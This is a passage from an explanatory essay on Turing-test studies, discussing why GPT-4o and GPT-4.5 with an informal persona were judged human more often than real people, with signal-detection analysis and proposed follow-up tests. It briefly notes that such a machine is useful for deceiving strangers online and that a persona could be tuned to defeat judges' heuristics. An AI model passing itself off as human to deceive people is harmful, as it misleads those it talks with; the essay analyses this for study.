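Rathi and colleagues' experiment gives some support to Jones and Bergen's explanation that a machine can match a judge's idea of a human better than a real person does. When GPT-4o's prompt told it to write informally and make mistakes, the readers judged it to be human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they did the real people. They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they weren't simply inattentive. When GPT-4o was the judge, it also judged this version of itself to be human more often than it did real people. Language models learn about people from human writing, so they may have picked up much the same idea of a typical human as the readers had.

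This explanation can account for almost any mistake afterwards, because whenever a judge picks the machine, one can say the machine was closer to the judge's idea of a human. Researchers could test it more strictly by asking judges to describe or rate a typical human witness before the game, then checking whether the answers predict whom they choose. They could also coach human witnesses to adopt the machine's persona. If the explanation is right, the coached witnesses should win many of the games that uncoached ones lost.

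Sensitivity can also quantify the objection that a machine with a 73% win rate is distinguishable from people. A judge who has no preference for either window and is right only 27% of the time has a d′ of about −1.2, which is further from zero than people's d′ on GPT-5's story answers, where they were mostly right. A 73% win rate is therefore better evidence that the conversations differ than a 50% win rate would be.

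Jones and Bergen reasonably reply that some people also seem more human than others, but that doesn't remove the difference. It makes more sense to say that the machine passes a test of imitation without being identical to the people it imitates. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man played the part, and being wrong more often surely counts as passing. For somebody who wants to deceive strangers online, a machine that seems more human than people is also more useful than one that seems equally human.

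Knowing about the reversal doesn't help a judge much. Choosing the witness who seems less human works against GPT-4.5 with the persona, but it would have been right in only 36% of the games against the same model without it, and the judge doesn't know which version is playing. A designer could also tone the persona down until the machine won half its games. Then neither the judge's first impression nor its opposite would beat chance, although a detector such as GPTZero might still tell the two witnesses apart.
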